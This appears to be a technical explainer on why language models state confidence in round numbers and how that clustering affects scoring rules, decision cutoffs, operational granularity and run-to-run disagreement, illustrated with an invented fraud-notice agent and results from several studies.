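These tests have limits. Translating 95 percent to a scale that ends at 73 takes arithmetic, and a model that skips it may give a convenient round number instead. On the scale from 3 to 38, up to a fifth of a model's answers did not follow the instructions, so the results mix rounding with a failure to use the scale. The tests also cannot separate the effect of how often numbers appear in training text from the effect of human convention, since either would make a model more likely to answer 70 on a scale that ends at 73. Jhang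 had a similar problem. Models' answers matched percentage cues far less often on smaller response scales, but Jhang could not tell whether the models copied less or had fewer matching numbers available.

Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, provides further evidence against the idea that models state round numbers because their estimates are coarse. Four models rated their confidence in their answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers, although all four models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its token probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of at least 0.62. When Gemma chose from ten verbal labels instead, its ratings varied and were related to whether it later stood by its answer,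 so the 0-to-100 format had failed to bring out distinctions that the model could make.

That does not mean the stated number is a rounded version of the probability that the answer is right. Kumaran later let the models either commit to their answers or withdraw them. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC for numbers and 0.13 for verbal labels. For token probabilities the difference was 0.02. A model's readiness to stand by an answer may vary in coarser steps than the evidence for that answer. If so, part of the clustering could accurately reflect that readiness rather than the evidence.

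*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible result using linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. On questions not used for training, probes of Qwen-2.5-7B-Base explained 55 percent of the variation in the model's accuracy and 85 percent of the variation in its stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no overlap. The model's internal activity contained information about its accuracy, but its stated confidence seemed to depend mainly on something else. Removing the rounding from such a model's stated confidence would therefore give finer numbers that don't necessarily match its accuracy any better.

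A learned habit of giving estimates in round numbers fits these results better than a coarse estimate or raw frequency does. The habit can explain why the numbers stay round when the scale changes, and why the same models avoid round numbers when asked for a random one. But the evidence is indirect, and a coarse internal state may still add to the clustering on some questions.

### The effect of post-training

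After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This *post-training* can drastically change which numbers a model tends to pick. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that, for picks from a range up to 30, post-training cut the share of multiples of ten from 1.12 times to 0.06 times what it would be if every number were equally likely.

Post-training appears to push stated confidence towards the top of the scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models tended to state higher confidence, and their token probabilities were also often close to 1. The base models varied more on both measures, although the two measures agreed only weakly. If token probabilities also bunch together, post-training may be removing some fine distinctions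 in confidence, not just hiding them through rounding.

This comparison concerns high values, which need not be round. A model could spread its answers evenly from 90 to 99 and have the same high average. A direct before-and-after count of round numbers is also hard because some base models do not answer the question. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) dropped a planned hypothesis when its base model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, failed to state any confidence. The available evidence is therefore not enough to determine how much of the rounding was already present in the base models.

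Training a model to be better calibrated does not necessarily spread out its stated probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and the training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines rewards for accurate confidence. Before this training, the models' stated confidence was already concentrated on a few high values. If a model hardly ever writes "40", the training has few chances to reward a 40 when it would be right. The reward lowered calibration error, but largely by moving answers from one common value to another. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics questions, accuracy fell by 39.1 percent while mean confidence changed by only 9.7 percent.

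Developers can reward variety directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one reward that favours little-used parts of the confidence scale and penalises crowded ones. A second reward is highest when an answer's confidence value is unique in its set. Neither reward alone makes the numbers more accurate, since a model could earn both by scattering its confidence values at random. The method therefore combines them with training meant to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

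A provider's update to the model behind the company's agent could change which round numbers the model gives most often. If many answers moved from 90 to 85, the agent would stop sending notices about those suppliers, even though their payment records had not changed.

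## What rounding costs on average

Rounding barely changes the *Brier score*, the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases, so lower is better. The outcome is 1 if the supplier is a fraud and 0 if it is innocent. An agent that states 0.90 scores 0.01 on a fraud and 0.81 on an innocent supplier. An agent that always states 0.50 scores 0.25.

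### The cost of reporting a rounded value

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability cannot expect a score of zero. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through a forecast of 0.6. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.4² with probability 0.6 and a penalty of 0.6² with probability 0.4, or 0.24 in total. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected score is

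$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (p-r)^2.$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the case and is the same whatever probability the agent reports. The term (*p* − *r*)² is the amount added to the expected score by reporting *r* instead of *p*. If a supplier's true probability of fraud is 0.92 and the agent reports 0.90, the expected score rises from 0.0736 to 0.0740.

Now suppose the agent rounds to the nearest multiple of a step *h*, and the true probabilities are spread evenly within each step. The error *e* is then equally likely to take any value from −*h*/2 to *h*/2, and its average square is

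$$\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2} e^2\,de = \frac{h^2}{12}.$$

If calibrated probabilities are spread evenly over the whole scale, their average Brier score before rounding is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), about 0.167. Rounding to the nearest 5 points adds about 0.0002 to that score, or 0.1 percent, and rounding to the nearest 10 adds about 0.0008, or 0.5 percent.

Overconfidence raises the Brier score far more than rounding does. A 10-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy, like GPT-5.2's, adds at least 0.10², or 0.01, nearly 50 times as much as rounding to the nearest five points.

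The *h*²/12 result also requires a focal value close to every true probability, and many models lack low ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per mathematics question from each of three open models. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also had mostly high values. The paper proves a lower bound for this situation. If *m* is the chance that the model states a value less than δ away from *p*, the expected Brier score is at least

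$$p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m),$$

because every value outside that range adds at least δ². Suppose a model never states less than 0.80 and the true probability is 0.40. The extra cost is then at least 0.16, more than 700 times the average cost of five-point rounding. Wide gaps like this one do much more damage to the average score than the five-point spacing between 85, 90 and 95.

### The smallest possible error with *k* values

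Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, calculate the minimum average error of a model that uses only *k* different numbers. They measure absolute error in percentage points, without squaring it. If the model divides the scale into *k* equal bins and reports the midpoint of each, every bin is 100/*k* points wide. The average distance from the midpoint is a quarter of that width, so the minimum is

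$$\text{floor}(k) = \frac{25}{k}.$$

The formula is correct for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 100. The derivation assumes equal bins, but unequal bins cannot give a lower average error. A bin of width *w* contains a share *w*/100 of the inputs and has an average error of *w*/4, so the total is the sum of *w*²/400 over all bins. With a fixed total width, that sum is smallest when the widths are equal. The 21 multiples of five have an average error of 1.25 points, close to the minimum of 1.19. They miss the minimum only because the values 0 and 100 are at the ends of the scale.

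For squared error, the same bins give an average loss of 1/(12*k*²). The 15 to 28 values that Dai and Wang counted are not evenly spaced, but if they were, the loss would be between 0.0001 (for 28 values) and 0.0004 (for 15).

Petridis and his co-authors used the floor to interpret an experiment on 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase that described it as a probability. In a separate request, they asked the model what number that phrase meant. A model that always answered 50 would miss the original number by 25 points on average.

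| Model | Distinct numbers returned | Floor (points) | Measured error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

GPT-5.4 returned the fewest distinct numbers of these five models and had the second-smallest error. Gemma 4 8B returned the most and had a far larger error. It also changed its choice of words more than any other model when it was given the same number again, and such inconsistency can produce extra values that carry no information. Returning more distinct numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model's estimates are finer.

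A model could score below the floor in this experiment, because the random draws produced only 26 different whole numbers. gpt-oss-20b returned 23 distinct values, so it could have matched 23 of the 26 inputs exactly and had an error well below its floor of 1.09. The task tests translation between words and numbers, which is easier to score than a judgment about fraud but only loosely related to it.

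### Rounding in a forecasting tournament

The largest test of rounding uses human forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

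The forecasters could use any whole percentage, but 49 percent of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25 percent were other multiples of five. The combined share of 74 percent is lower than that of any model Dai and Wang tested.

Friedman and his co-authors scored the original forecasts, moved each one to the midpoint of a wider bin, and scored them again. They then calculated the percentage change in the Brier score for each question and averaged those changes.

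| Group | Original mean score | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of performers in each year. The figures for all forecasters roughly match *h*²/12. Seven equal bins are each about 14 points wide, which gives 0.0017, or 1.1 percent of the original score.

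The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because they are percentages of very small scores. If a superforecaster gives 99 percent to an event that happens, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 93 percent, the midpoint of the top bin, raises the score about fiftyfold, to about 0.005, even though both forecasts were good. The median loss for superforecasters with seven bins was 10.2 percent, which is a better guide to a typical question.

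These results are for bins much wider than five points, and rounding reduced accuracy most for the most accurate forecasters. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be legitimate, but that using too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. The forecasts were also about future events, whereas the company's agent judges something that has already happened. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present and past than about the future, but they had no data to test this.

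### Are the last digits empty?

Friedman and his co-authors also found, for each forecaster, the smallest number of bins at which rounding caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. This may mean that even the best forecasters can distinguish only about eleven levels of probability, and that any finer precision is noise.

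Others object that a loss can be real but too small to detect, and the arithmetic supports them. Assume a calibrated forecaster with an expected score of 0.093, the superforecasters' average, and rounding errors spread evenly within each step. Because individual outcomes vary by chance, the expected loss from five-point rounding would reach twice its standard error only after about 7,100 independent forecasts. Ten-point rounding would require about 1,800, still far more than the 380 questions in the whole tournament.

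The study shows a sign of the same problem. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that this could come from practice but also from larger samples, which make smaller losses detectable. They deliberately chose a conservative threshold, so 11.3 bins is better treated as a minimum.

There is also little reason to think people have a fixed set of levels in their heads. A forecaster who cannot decide between 90 and 95 might write 92. That number is uncertain by several points, but it still shows which way the forecaster leans, and rounding would lose that information.

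Failing to detect a loss from rounding does not prove that the fine digits mean anything. If an agent's real estimate is 90 and it adds a random amount of up to 2.5 points either way, the random digits worsen its expected score by 0.0002, the same loss a precise forecaster would take from rounding to the nearest five points. After accounting for skill and practice, Friedman and his co-authors found no clear sign that people who used fewer multiples of ten gained more from precision. To find out whether an agent's 93s differ from its 91s, the company would have to check whether a larger share of the 93s turn out to be frauds, which takes a great many resolved cases.

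### Equal steps and unequal odds

The Brier score gives equal weight to a 2.5-point error anywhere on the scale, but such an error changes the *odds* much more near certainty. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90 percent is 9 to 1, 95 percent is 19 to 1, 99 percent is 99 to 1, and 100 percent has no finite odds.

If the agent is calibrated, one in ten of the notices it sends at 90 percent confidence concerns an innocent supplier. The share falls to one in twenty at 95 percent and one in a hundred at 99 percent. An agent that rounds to the nearest five points uses "95" for everything from 92.5 to 97.5 percent, which covers odds from about 12 to 1 up to 39 to 1. Its "50" covers a much narrower range of odds, from 0.9 to 1 up to 1.1 to 1.

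The *logarithmic score* registers this difference. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the expected cost of reporting *r* instead of *p* is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

| True probability | Reported | True odds | Reported odds | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 55% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
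| 92.5% | 95% | 12.3 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0057 |
| 97.5% | 100% | 39 to 1 | no finite odds | 0.0006 | infinite |

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 or 100 percent that turns out to be wrong. In the tournament, 19 percent of forecasts were exactly 0 or 100, so Friedman and his co-authors had to change them to 1 and 99 before they could use this score. They then rounded every forecast of 86 percent or more to the middle of that bin. This made the median score 55 percent worse for superforecasters but 7.5 percent better for all forecasters together, because many of them had been too sure and rounding moved their extreme forecasts away from 100 percent.

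Rounding could help an overconfident model in the same way. If a model is right 79 percent of the time when it states 100 percent, replacing every 100 with 93 would reduce the Brier penalty for miscalibration from 0.044 to 0.020. But the improvement would come from lowering the numbers, which the company could do without making them coarser.

### Small errors that change the action

Even a score that properly weighted the top of the scale would average over all cases, whereas the company's rule depends only on whether each number reaches 90. Suppose one supplier's true probability of fraud is 89 percent and the agent writes 90. The error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score for that case, and the company sends a notice it would not have sent at 89. Another supplier's true probability is 65 percent and the agent writes 85. This error adds 0.04, 400 times as much, but the company sends no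 notice either way.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, make the same point about a simulated robot. Their model estimates the probability that pushing an object will cause an accident, and a rule allows the push only if that probability is no higher than a cutoff τ. If *q*\* is the true probability, they define the cost of a decision as

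$$\text{regret} = \begin{cases} |q^* - \tau| & \text{if the action is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the action is right.} \end{cases}$$

One kind of training made the model assign 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulations. With the old cutoff, the robot rejected too many safe pushes. It lost an average of about 3 percent of the value of a successful push per decision, compared with a model that learned from the same feedback without this distortion. When Shi and colleagues excluded physically impossible outcomes, the average loss fell below 1 percent even though about 29 points of probability were still in the wrong place, so most of the probability error no longer affected the decisions.

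By this measure, the notice about the supplier at 89 percent is a small mistake, with a regret of 0.01. The regret is that small only if 90 percent is the right cutoff and the underlying probability is close to it. If an overconfident agent writes 90 for a supplier at 70 percent, the regret is 0.20.

Small rounding errors can greatly change the number of notices. If 100 suppliers each have an 89 percent probability of fraud and the agent writes 90 for all of them, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, but the company sends 100 notices instead of none.

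## What happens when the cutoff moves

Raising a cutoff by one point on a finely graded scale changes a few verdicts. With clustered probabilities, the same small move usually changes almost none, but occasionally it changes a large share of them. To see why, let *p*ᵥ be the share of cases for which the agent states the value *v*. If the rule requires at least *t*, the share of cases that pass is

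$$G(t) = \sum_{v \ge t} p_v.$$

### A staircase with few steps

As *t* rises, *G*(*t*) stays level until *t* moves past a value that the agent uses, then drops by the share of estimates equal to that value. In the earlier invented example, the first agent gave four of the ten suppliers 95, two 90, two 85, one 80 and one 72. Six suppliers pass at any whole-number cutoff from 86 to 90, four pass at any from 91 to 95, and none pass above that. With the second agent, whose ten estimates were all different, the number that pass falls one at a time, from seven at a cutoff of 86 to none at 97.

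An agent that uses *k* different values can produce only *k* + 1 different outcomes, including "everyone passes" and "nobody passes". Qwen3-32B used eight values when it labelled film reviews, so the 101 whole-number cutoffs from 0 to 100 give just nine different results.

The effect of moving a cutoff can be very uneven. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 in 42.1 percent of its answers to test questions. That figure only illustrates what might happen with payment records. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 suppliers and its numbers follow the same distribution. If the company changes its rule from "at least 95" to "above 95", 421 suppliers stop passing. If it raises the cutoff from 91 to 94, only suppliers at 91, 92 or 93 are affected, and there can be at most 58 of them, because 94.2 percent of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five and the other 5.8 percent could be anywhere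 on the scale. If the agent's answers were spread evenly from 80 to 100, the change at 95 would affect about 48 suppliers and the move from 91 to 94 about 143.

People often refer to "a 95 percent threshold" without saying whether 95 itself passes. Beyazit and colleagues count a case as positive only if its probability is above the threshold. Dai and Wang do the same in one of their measures, which counts an answer as high-confidence if its confidence is above 0.90 or, in an alternative version, above 0.95. The 0.95 version therefore counts every 95 from GPT-5.2 as low confidence. Changing the rule to "at least 0.95" would reclassify 42.1 percent of the answers as high-confidence.

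A programmer who typed ">" instead of "≥" in the company's rule would exclude every supplier at 90. Rounding errors can also matter at a focal value. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 0.9 comes out slightly below 0.1. If an agent is 90 percent confident that there is no fraud and the software converts this to a probability of fraud, the result fails a cutoff of "at least 0.1". This negligible error changes the verdict on every supplier with that value.

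Clustering can also mislead an engineer who tests how much the choice of cutoff matters. Cutoffs of 92, 93 and 94 may produce nearly identical results, which makes the rule look robust, even though moving the cutoff from 90 to 91 may change a third of the verdicts. A useful test has to include cutoffs on both sides of the nearest values where the stated probabilities cluster.

### An accuracy target between two steps

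A company may start from a target instead of a cutoff, such as getting 98 percent of automatic decisions right, and have a person handle the other cases. Merdjanovska and colleagues show how clustering interferes with such a target, using Qwen3-32B's labels for 872 film reviews. The software rejects the labels with the lowest stated confidence.

| Labels rejected | Share rejected | Labels kept | Accuracy of kept labels | Wrong labels kept |
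|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 23.6% | 667 | 97.9% | about 14 |
| 345 | 39.7% | 527 | 98.7% | about 7 |

The 140 labels that separate these two rows all share one stated value, so no cutoff can split them. To reach 98 percent accuracy, the software has to reject all 140, even though about 133 are right. The company would then pay someone to check 140 reviews to catch about seven mistakes.

The result in this example depends partly on luck. With 13 wrong labels among the 667 film reviews instead of 14, accuracy would have been just over 98 percent, the lower cutoff would have met the target, and the company would have rejected 23.6 percent instead of 39.7 percent. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 667 labels is about half a percentage point, so this test can't show whether the lower cutoff would meet the target on new reviews.

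The wide gap between the rows does not depend on that luck. With a finely graded score, making up a shortfall of a tenth of a point would normally take a few more rejections. When the researchers used such a score, calculated from token probabilities, they reached 98 percent accuracy by rejecting 28.1 percent of the labels.

### How far apart the available settings are

Accuracy alone is too crude a target for the company, because a false notice and a missed fraud do different kinds of harm. *Recall* is the share of frauds for which the company sends a notice. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent suppliers for which it sends one, and *precision* is the share of notices that concern real frauds. Each cutoff produces one combination of these rates, called an *operating point*.

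Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 past suppliers, of which 100 were frauds. The agent states 95, 90, 85, 80 or some number below 80, with these invented results:

| Rule | Notices | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95 | 35 | 30% | 0.6% | 86% |
| At least 90 | 105 | 75% | 3.3% | 71% |
| At least 85 | 185 | 85% | 11.1% | 46% |
| At least 80 | 395 | 95% | 33.3% | 24% |

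If the company wants at least 80 percent of its notices to be right, it has to use a cutoff of 95 and miss 70 of the 100 frauds. If it has enough staff to follow up 60 notices, it has to choose between 35 notices and 105.

Beyazit and colleagues measure this coarseness with *operational granularity*. They divide a scale such as recall, from 0 to 1, into cells of equal width *s* and look for the smallest width at which no cell is empty:

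$$g = \min\{\,s : \text{every cell } [ms, (m+1)s) \text{ from 0 to 1 contains an attainable value}\,\}.$$

In the invented table, the attainable recalls are 30, 75, 85 and 95 percent, plus 0 when nobody passes and 100 when everybody does. If cells are 26 points wide, with boundaries at 0, 26, 52 and 78 percent, every cell contains at least one attainable value. If cells are 25 points wide or less, at least one is empty, so the operational granularity is about 0.25.

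No cutoff gives a recall between 30 and 75 percent, a gap of 45 points. The widest gap is always at least as wide as the granularity, and it can be almost twice as wide because the granularity depends on where the cell boundaries fall.

The researchers calculated granularity for three models on 11 pooled datasets of yes-or-no questions. Smaller numbers mean finer control.

| Source of the probability | Distinct values | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
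|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, stated | 16 | 0.080 | 0.450 | 0.191 |
| Nova Pro, stated | 23 | 0.085 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| Qwen, stated | 21 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Qwen, token probability | 41,671 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The 0.450 for Claude 3 Sonnet means that recall has a gap at least 45 percentage points wide that no cutoff can reach. Moving the cutoff by one point might make recall jump from, say, 40 to 85 percent. If the target recall were in the middle of that gap, the best cutoff would miss it by more than 20 points. With Qwen's token probabilities, some cutoff always comes within about three points of the target.

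Within Qwen, token probabilities improve recall granularity from 0.219 to 0.028, about eightfold. Comparing 0.450 with 0.028 exaggerates the benefit because those figures come from different models. The table also shows that having more distinct values doesn't reliably give finer control over the results of a cutoff. Nova Pro used more values than Claude but had coarser control over false positives. Qwen's recall granularity is still 0.028 with 41,671 token probabilities because many of them fall in the same part of the scale.

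Fine control is useful only if the probabilities are informative. Beyazit and colleagues point out that evenly distributed random numbers would minimise granularity. An agent that assigned such numbers to suppliers would let the company choose almost any recall, but its notices would be no better than guesses. Reports of granularity therefore need to include a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

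Some uses need finer control than others. Beyazit and colleagues suggest that steps of 0.25 in precision might be enough for classifying sentiment but not for medical diagnosis. They also give the example of a fraud model that blocks banking transactions, which needs both high recall and few false positives. The company also needs both, and a false notice to an outside authority may be harder to undo than a blocked payment.

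### Straight lines between distant points

Clustering also distorts comparisons between methods of estimating confidence. Researchers often compare these methods with an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share that the software rejects. The area under this curve, AUARC, summarises performance over all rejection rates. How a researcher connects the points on the curve matters a great deal when there are only eight distinct confidence values, but hardly at all when there are thousands, because the points are then so close together.

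A straight line between the two film-review points reaches 98 percent accuracy at a rejection rate of about 25.6 percent, but no cutoff produces that result. A stepwise curve stays at 97.9 percent accuracy until the next available cutoff, which rejects 39.7 percent of the labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated AUARC both ways for five methods, averaging over their four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B.

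| Method | Straight lines | Rank | Steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four runs that agree | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four runs | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

When the cutoff moves, the method that counts agreement between runs drops from first place to last. It also drops from first to last among the four methods tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where its score falls from 0.814 to 0.703. The token probabilities score the same at either cutoff because there are no wide gaps between their values.

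Most of the error probably comes from the end of the curve, where accuracy is set by convention to 100 percent when the software rejects everything. In an invented example, four runs agree unanimously on 85 percent of cases, and the label is right in 70 percent of those. No cutoff can split this group, so the last real point on the curve is at 15 percent rejected and 70 percent accuracy. A straight line from there to 100 percent accuracy adds a triangle with an area of 0.85 × 0.30 / 2, or about 0.13. This is close to the 0.125 drop in AUARC for agreement between runs in the experiment. That drop shrinks the method's advantage over random confidence scores, which had an AUARC of 0.652, from 0.156 to 0.031.

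Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the public code of several earlier studies and found that they used straight lines. Those studies' published rankings may therefore favour methods with few distinct values.

Software can reach points between two cutoffs by keeping a random selection of the tied labels, which is one defence of drawing straight lines between them. In the film-review example, it could keep a random 118 of the 140 tied labels. The kept labels would then be 98 percent accurate on average, and the software would reject only about 26 percent, close to the figure on the straight line. This does not work at the end of the curve, because a random selection from a group in which 70 percent of the labels are right will still be about 70 percent right, however small the selection.

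AUROC makes a similar allowance by counting a tie as half, which amounts to drawing straight lines between the attainable combinations of recall and false positive rate. The company could achieve the combinations along those lines, on average, by drawing lots among tied suppliers. But that would mean reporting one supplier and sparing another with the same stated probability, which would be hard to justify to the supplier it reported. So a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that the company can find a suitable cutoff.

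### When too many cases share the highest value

The highest value that a model uses limits how strict a cutoff can be. If many false claims have that value, the only way to exclude them is to reject everything. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call the crowding of scores into a few values *confidence saturation*. They had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions and then asked it whether each answer was correct. The strictest cutoff that accepted any answers still accepted 24 percent of the wrong ones, so someone who could tolerate only 5 percent would have no usable cutoff.

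Their experiment used the token probability of "yes", although they call both token probabilities and written numbers "verbalized confidence". Token probabilities can therefore cluster too, even though the test by Beyazit and colleagues had tens of thousands of distinct values.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure saturation by the share of pairs of answers that have different scores. That share was 67 percent, so 33 percent of pairs were tied. If the largest group of answers with the same score makes up a share *m* of all answers, the share of tied pairs is between *m*² and about *m*. The largest group therefore contains between about 33 and 57 percent of the answers.

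Written numbers can have the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4 percent of its answers to Dai and Wang's questions, so even the strictest cutoff, 100, would accept more than two thirds of its answers. It would also accept between 12 and 65 percent of its wrong answers, depending on which of the paper's conflicting figures is right. Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for nearly all of its answers in Kumaran's test, so every cutoff from 1 to 100 would accept nearly all of them.

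Rounding to whole percentages would do much less harm if the model used every percentage from 0 to 100. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They set a cutoff for each model on 250 English decisions, aiming for an error rate of 5 percent, then applied it to new data. One model, d1, normally returns unrounded probabilities. Rounding these to two decimals, which gives whole percentages, before setting the cutoff changed the error rate among accepted decisions by at most 0.6 percentage points.

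Another of their results could be a sign of saturation, but the evidence is weak. GPT-6 Luna Decisions returns probabilities to two decimals, and the researchers note that ties in such data flatten the curve relating errors to the share of decisions accepted. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cutoff fitted for Luna accepted none of the English test decisions. Ties among its highest probabilities could explain this, but so could poor performance. Across a wider group of similar tasks in many languages, Luna's probabilities scored slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. Jev, which also returns two decimals, accepted 63 percent of the English decisions with an error rate of 3.5 percent.

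### A debate over 90 or 92 percent

Suppose the company's managers disagree about whether the agent should need a probability of 90 or 92 percent before it notifies the authority. If the agent states only multiples of five, raising the cutoff from 90 to 92 excludes every supplier at 90 and no others. For an agent that used 90 as often as Llama 4 Maverick did, that would be more than a third of all the suppliers it reviewed. If the agent hardly ever stated 90 or 91, the change would have almost no effect. Raising the cutoff from 92 to 95 is a larger change, but it would make no difference with an agent that states only multiples of five.

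The same thing happens if the managers calculate the cutoff as *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the harm of a false notice divided by the harm of a missed fraud. When *r* is 9, the cutoff is 90 percent and suppliers at 90 get notices. Raising *r* to 9.1, a change nobody could justify with evidence, moves the cutoff to 90.1 percent, and none of those suppliers get notices. Raising *r* further, even to 19, changes no other notices because the cutoff does not go above 95 percent.

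In the invented test on 1,000 past suppliers, raising the cutoff from 90 to 92 reduces the notices from 105 to 35. The number of innocent suppliers reported falls from 30 to 5, and the number of frauds caught from 75 to 30. The change affects only the 70 suppliers at 90, of which 45, or 64 percent, were frauds. If the managers believe that a false notice does nine times as much harm as a missed fraud, 64 percent is far too low to justify a notice, even though the agent wrote "90 percent" for all 70.

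## What happens when the same case is asked again

Suppose the managers settle on a cutoff of 95 percent and stop arguing. The agent may still reach opposite verdicts when it reads one supplier's records twice. The *disagreement rate* is the probability that two independent runs on the same case do this. If each run passes with probability *q*, the rate is

$$D = 2q(1-q),$$

because either run can be the one that passes. The rate is zero when every run gives the same verdict and peaks at 50 percent when half of them pass.

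### The effective cutoff

A simple model with invented numbers shows how rounding affects this rate. On each run, the agent forms an estimate for a supplier, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *x* and a standard deviation σ of 2 points. The agent rounds the estimate to the nearest multiple of five and writes the result. The company sends a notice if the written number is at least 95.

Without rounding, a run would pass when the estimate reached 95. With rounding, it passes at 92.5, because the agent writes "95" for anything from there up to 97.5. The *effective cutoff* is therefore 92.5. More generally, if *u* is the highest value the agent uses that fails the rule and *v* is the lowest that passes, rounding to the nearest value gives

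$$c = \frac{u+v}{2}, \qquad q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The company's original cutoff of 90 has an effective cutoff of 87.5. Cutoffs of 91, 93 and 95 all have the same one, 92.5.

| Underlying level *x* | Runs that pass, unrounded | Disagreement rate, unrounded | Runs that pass, rounded | Disagreement rate, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
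| 88 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 90 | 1% | 1% | 11% | 19% |
| 92 | 7% | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| 93.75 | 27% | 39% | 73% | 39% |
| 95 | 50% | 50% | 89% | 19% |
| 97 | 84% | 27% | 99% | 2% |

Rounding raises the disagreement rate from about 12 to 48 percent for a supplier at 92, but lowers it from 50 to about 19 percent for one at 95. At 93.75, halfway between the written cutoff and the effective one, rounding leaves the rate unchanged.

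A real model may not round to the nearest value. An agent that always rounded up would write "95" for anything above 90, so the effective cutoff would be 90. The company can't work out the effective cutoff from its own rule without also knowing which values the agent uses and how the agent chooses between them.

### The total amount of disagreement

Rounding makes some suppliers' verdicts less stable and others' more stable. If suppliers are spread evenly along the scale, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Two runs disagree when the effective cutoff lies between their unrounded estimates, *x* + *e*₁ and *x* + *e*₂. For fixed noise values *e*₁ and *e*₂, that happens for every *x* in a stretch of the scale |*e*₁ − *e*₂| points long. Averaging over the noise gives

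$$\int D(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\,|e_1 - e_2| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

The total does not depend on the cutoff *c*, so it is the same at 95 as at 92.5. With noise of 2 points, there is as much disagreement as if every supplier in a zone 2.26 points wide, and no other supplier, got opposite verdicts. If 1,000 suppliers are spread evenly from 80 to 100, about 113 of them get opposite verdicts on two runs, with or without rounding.

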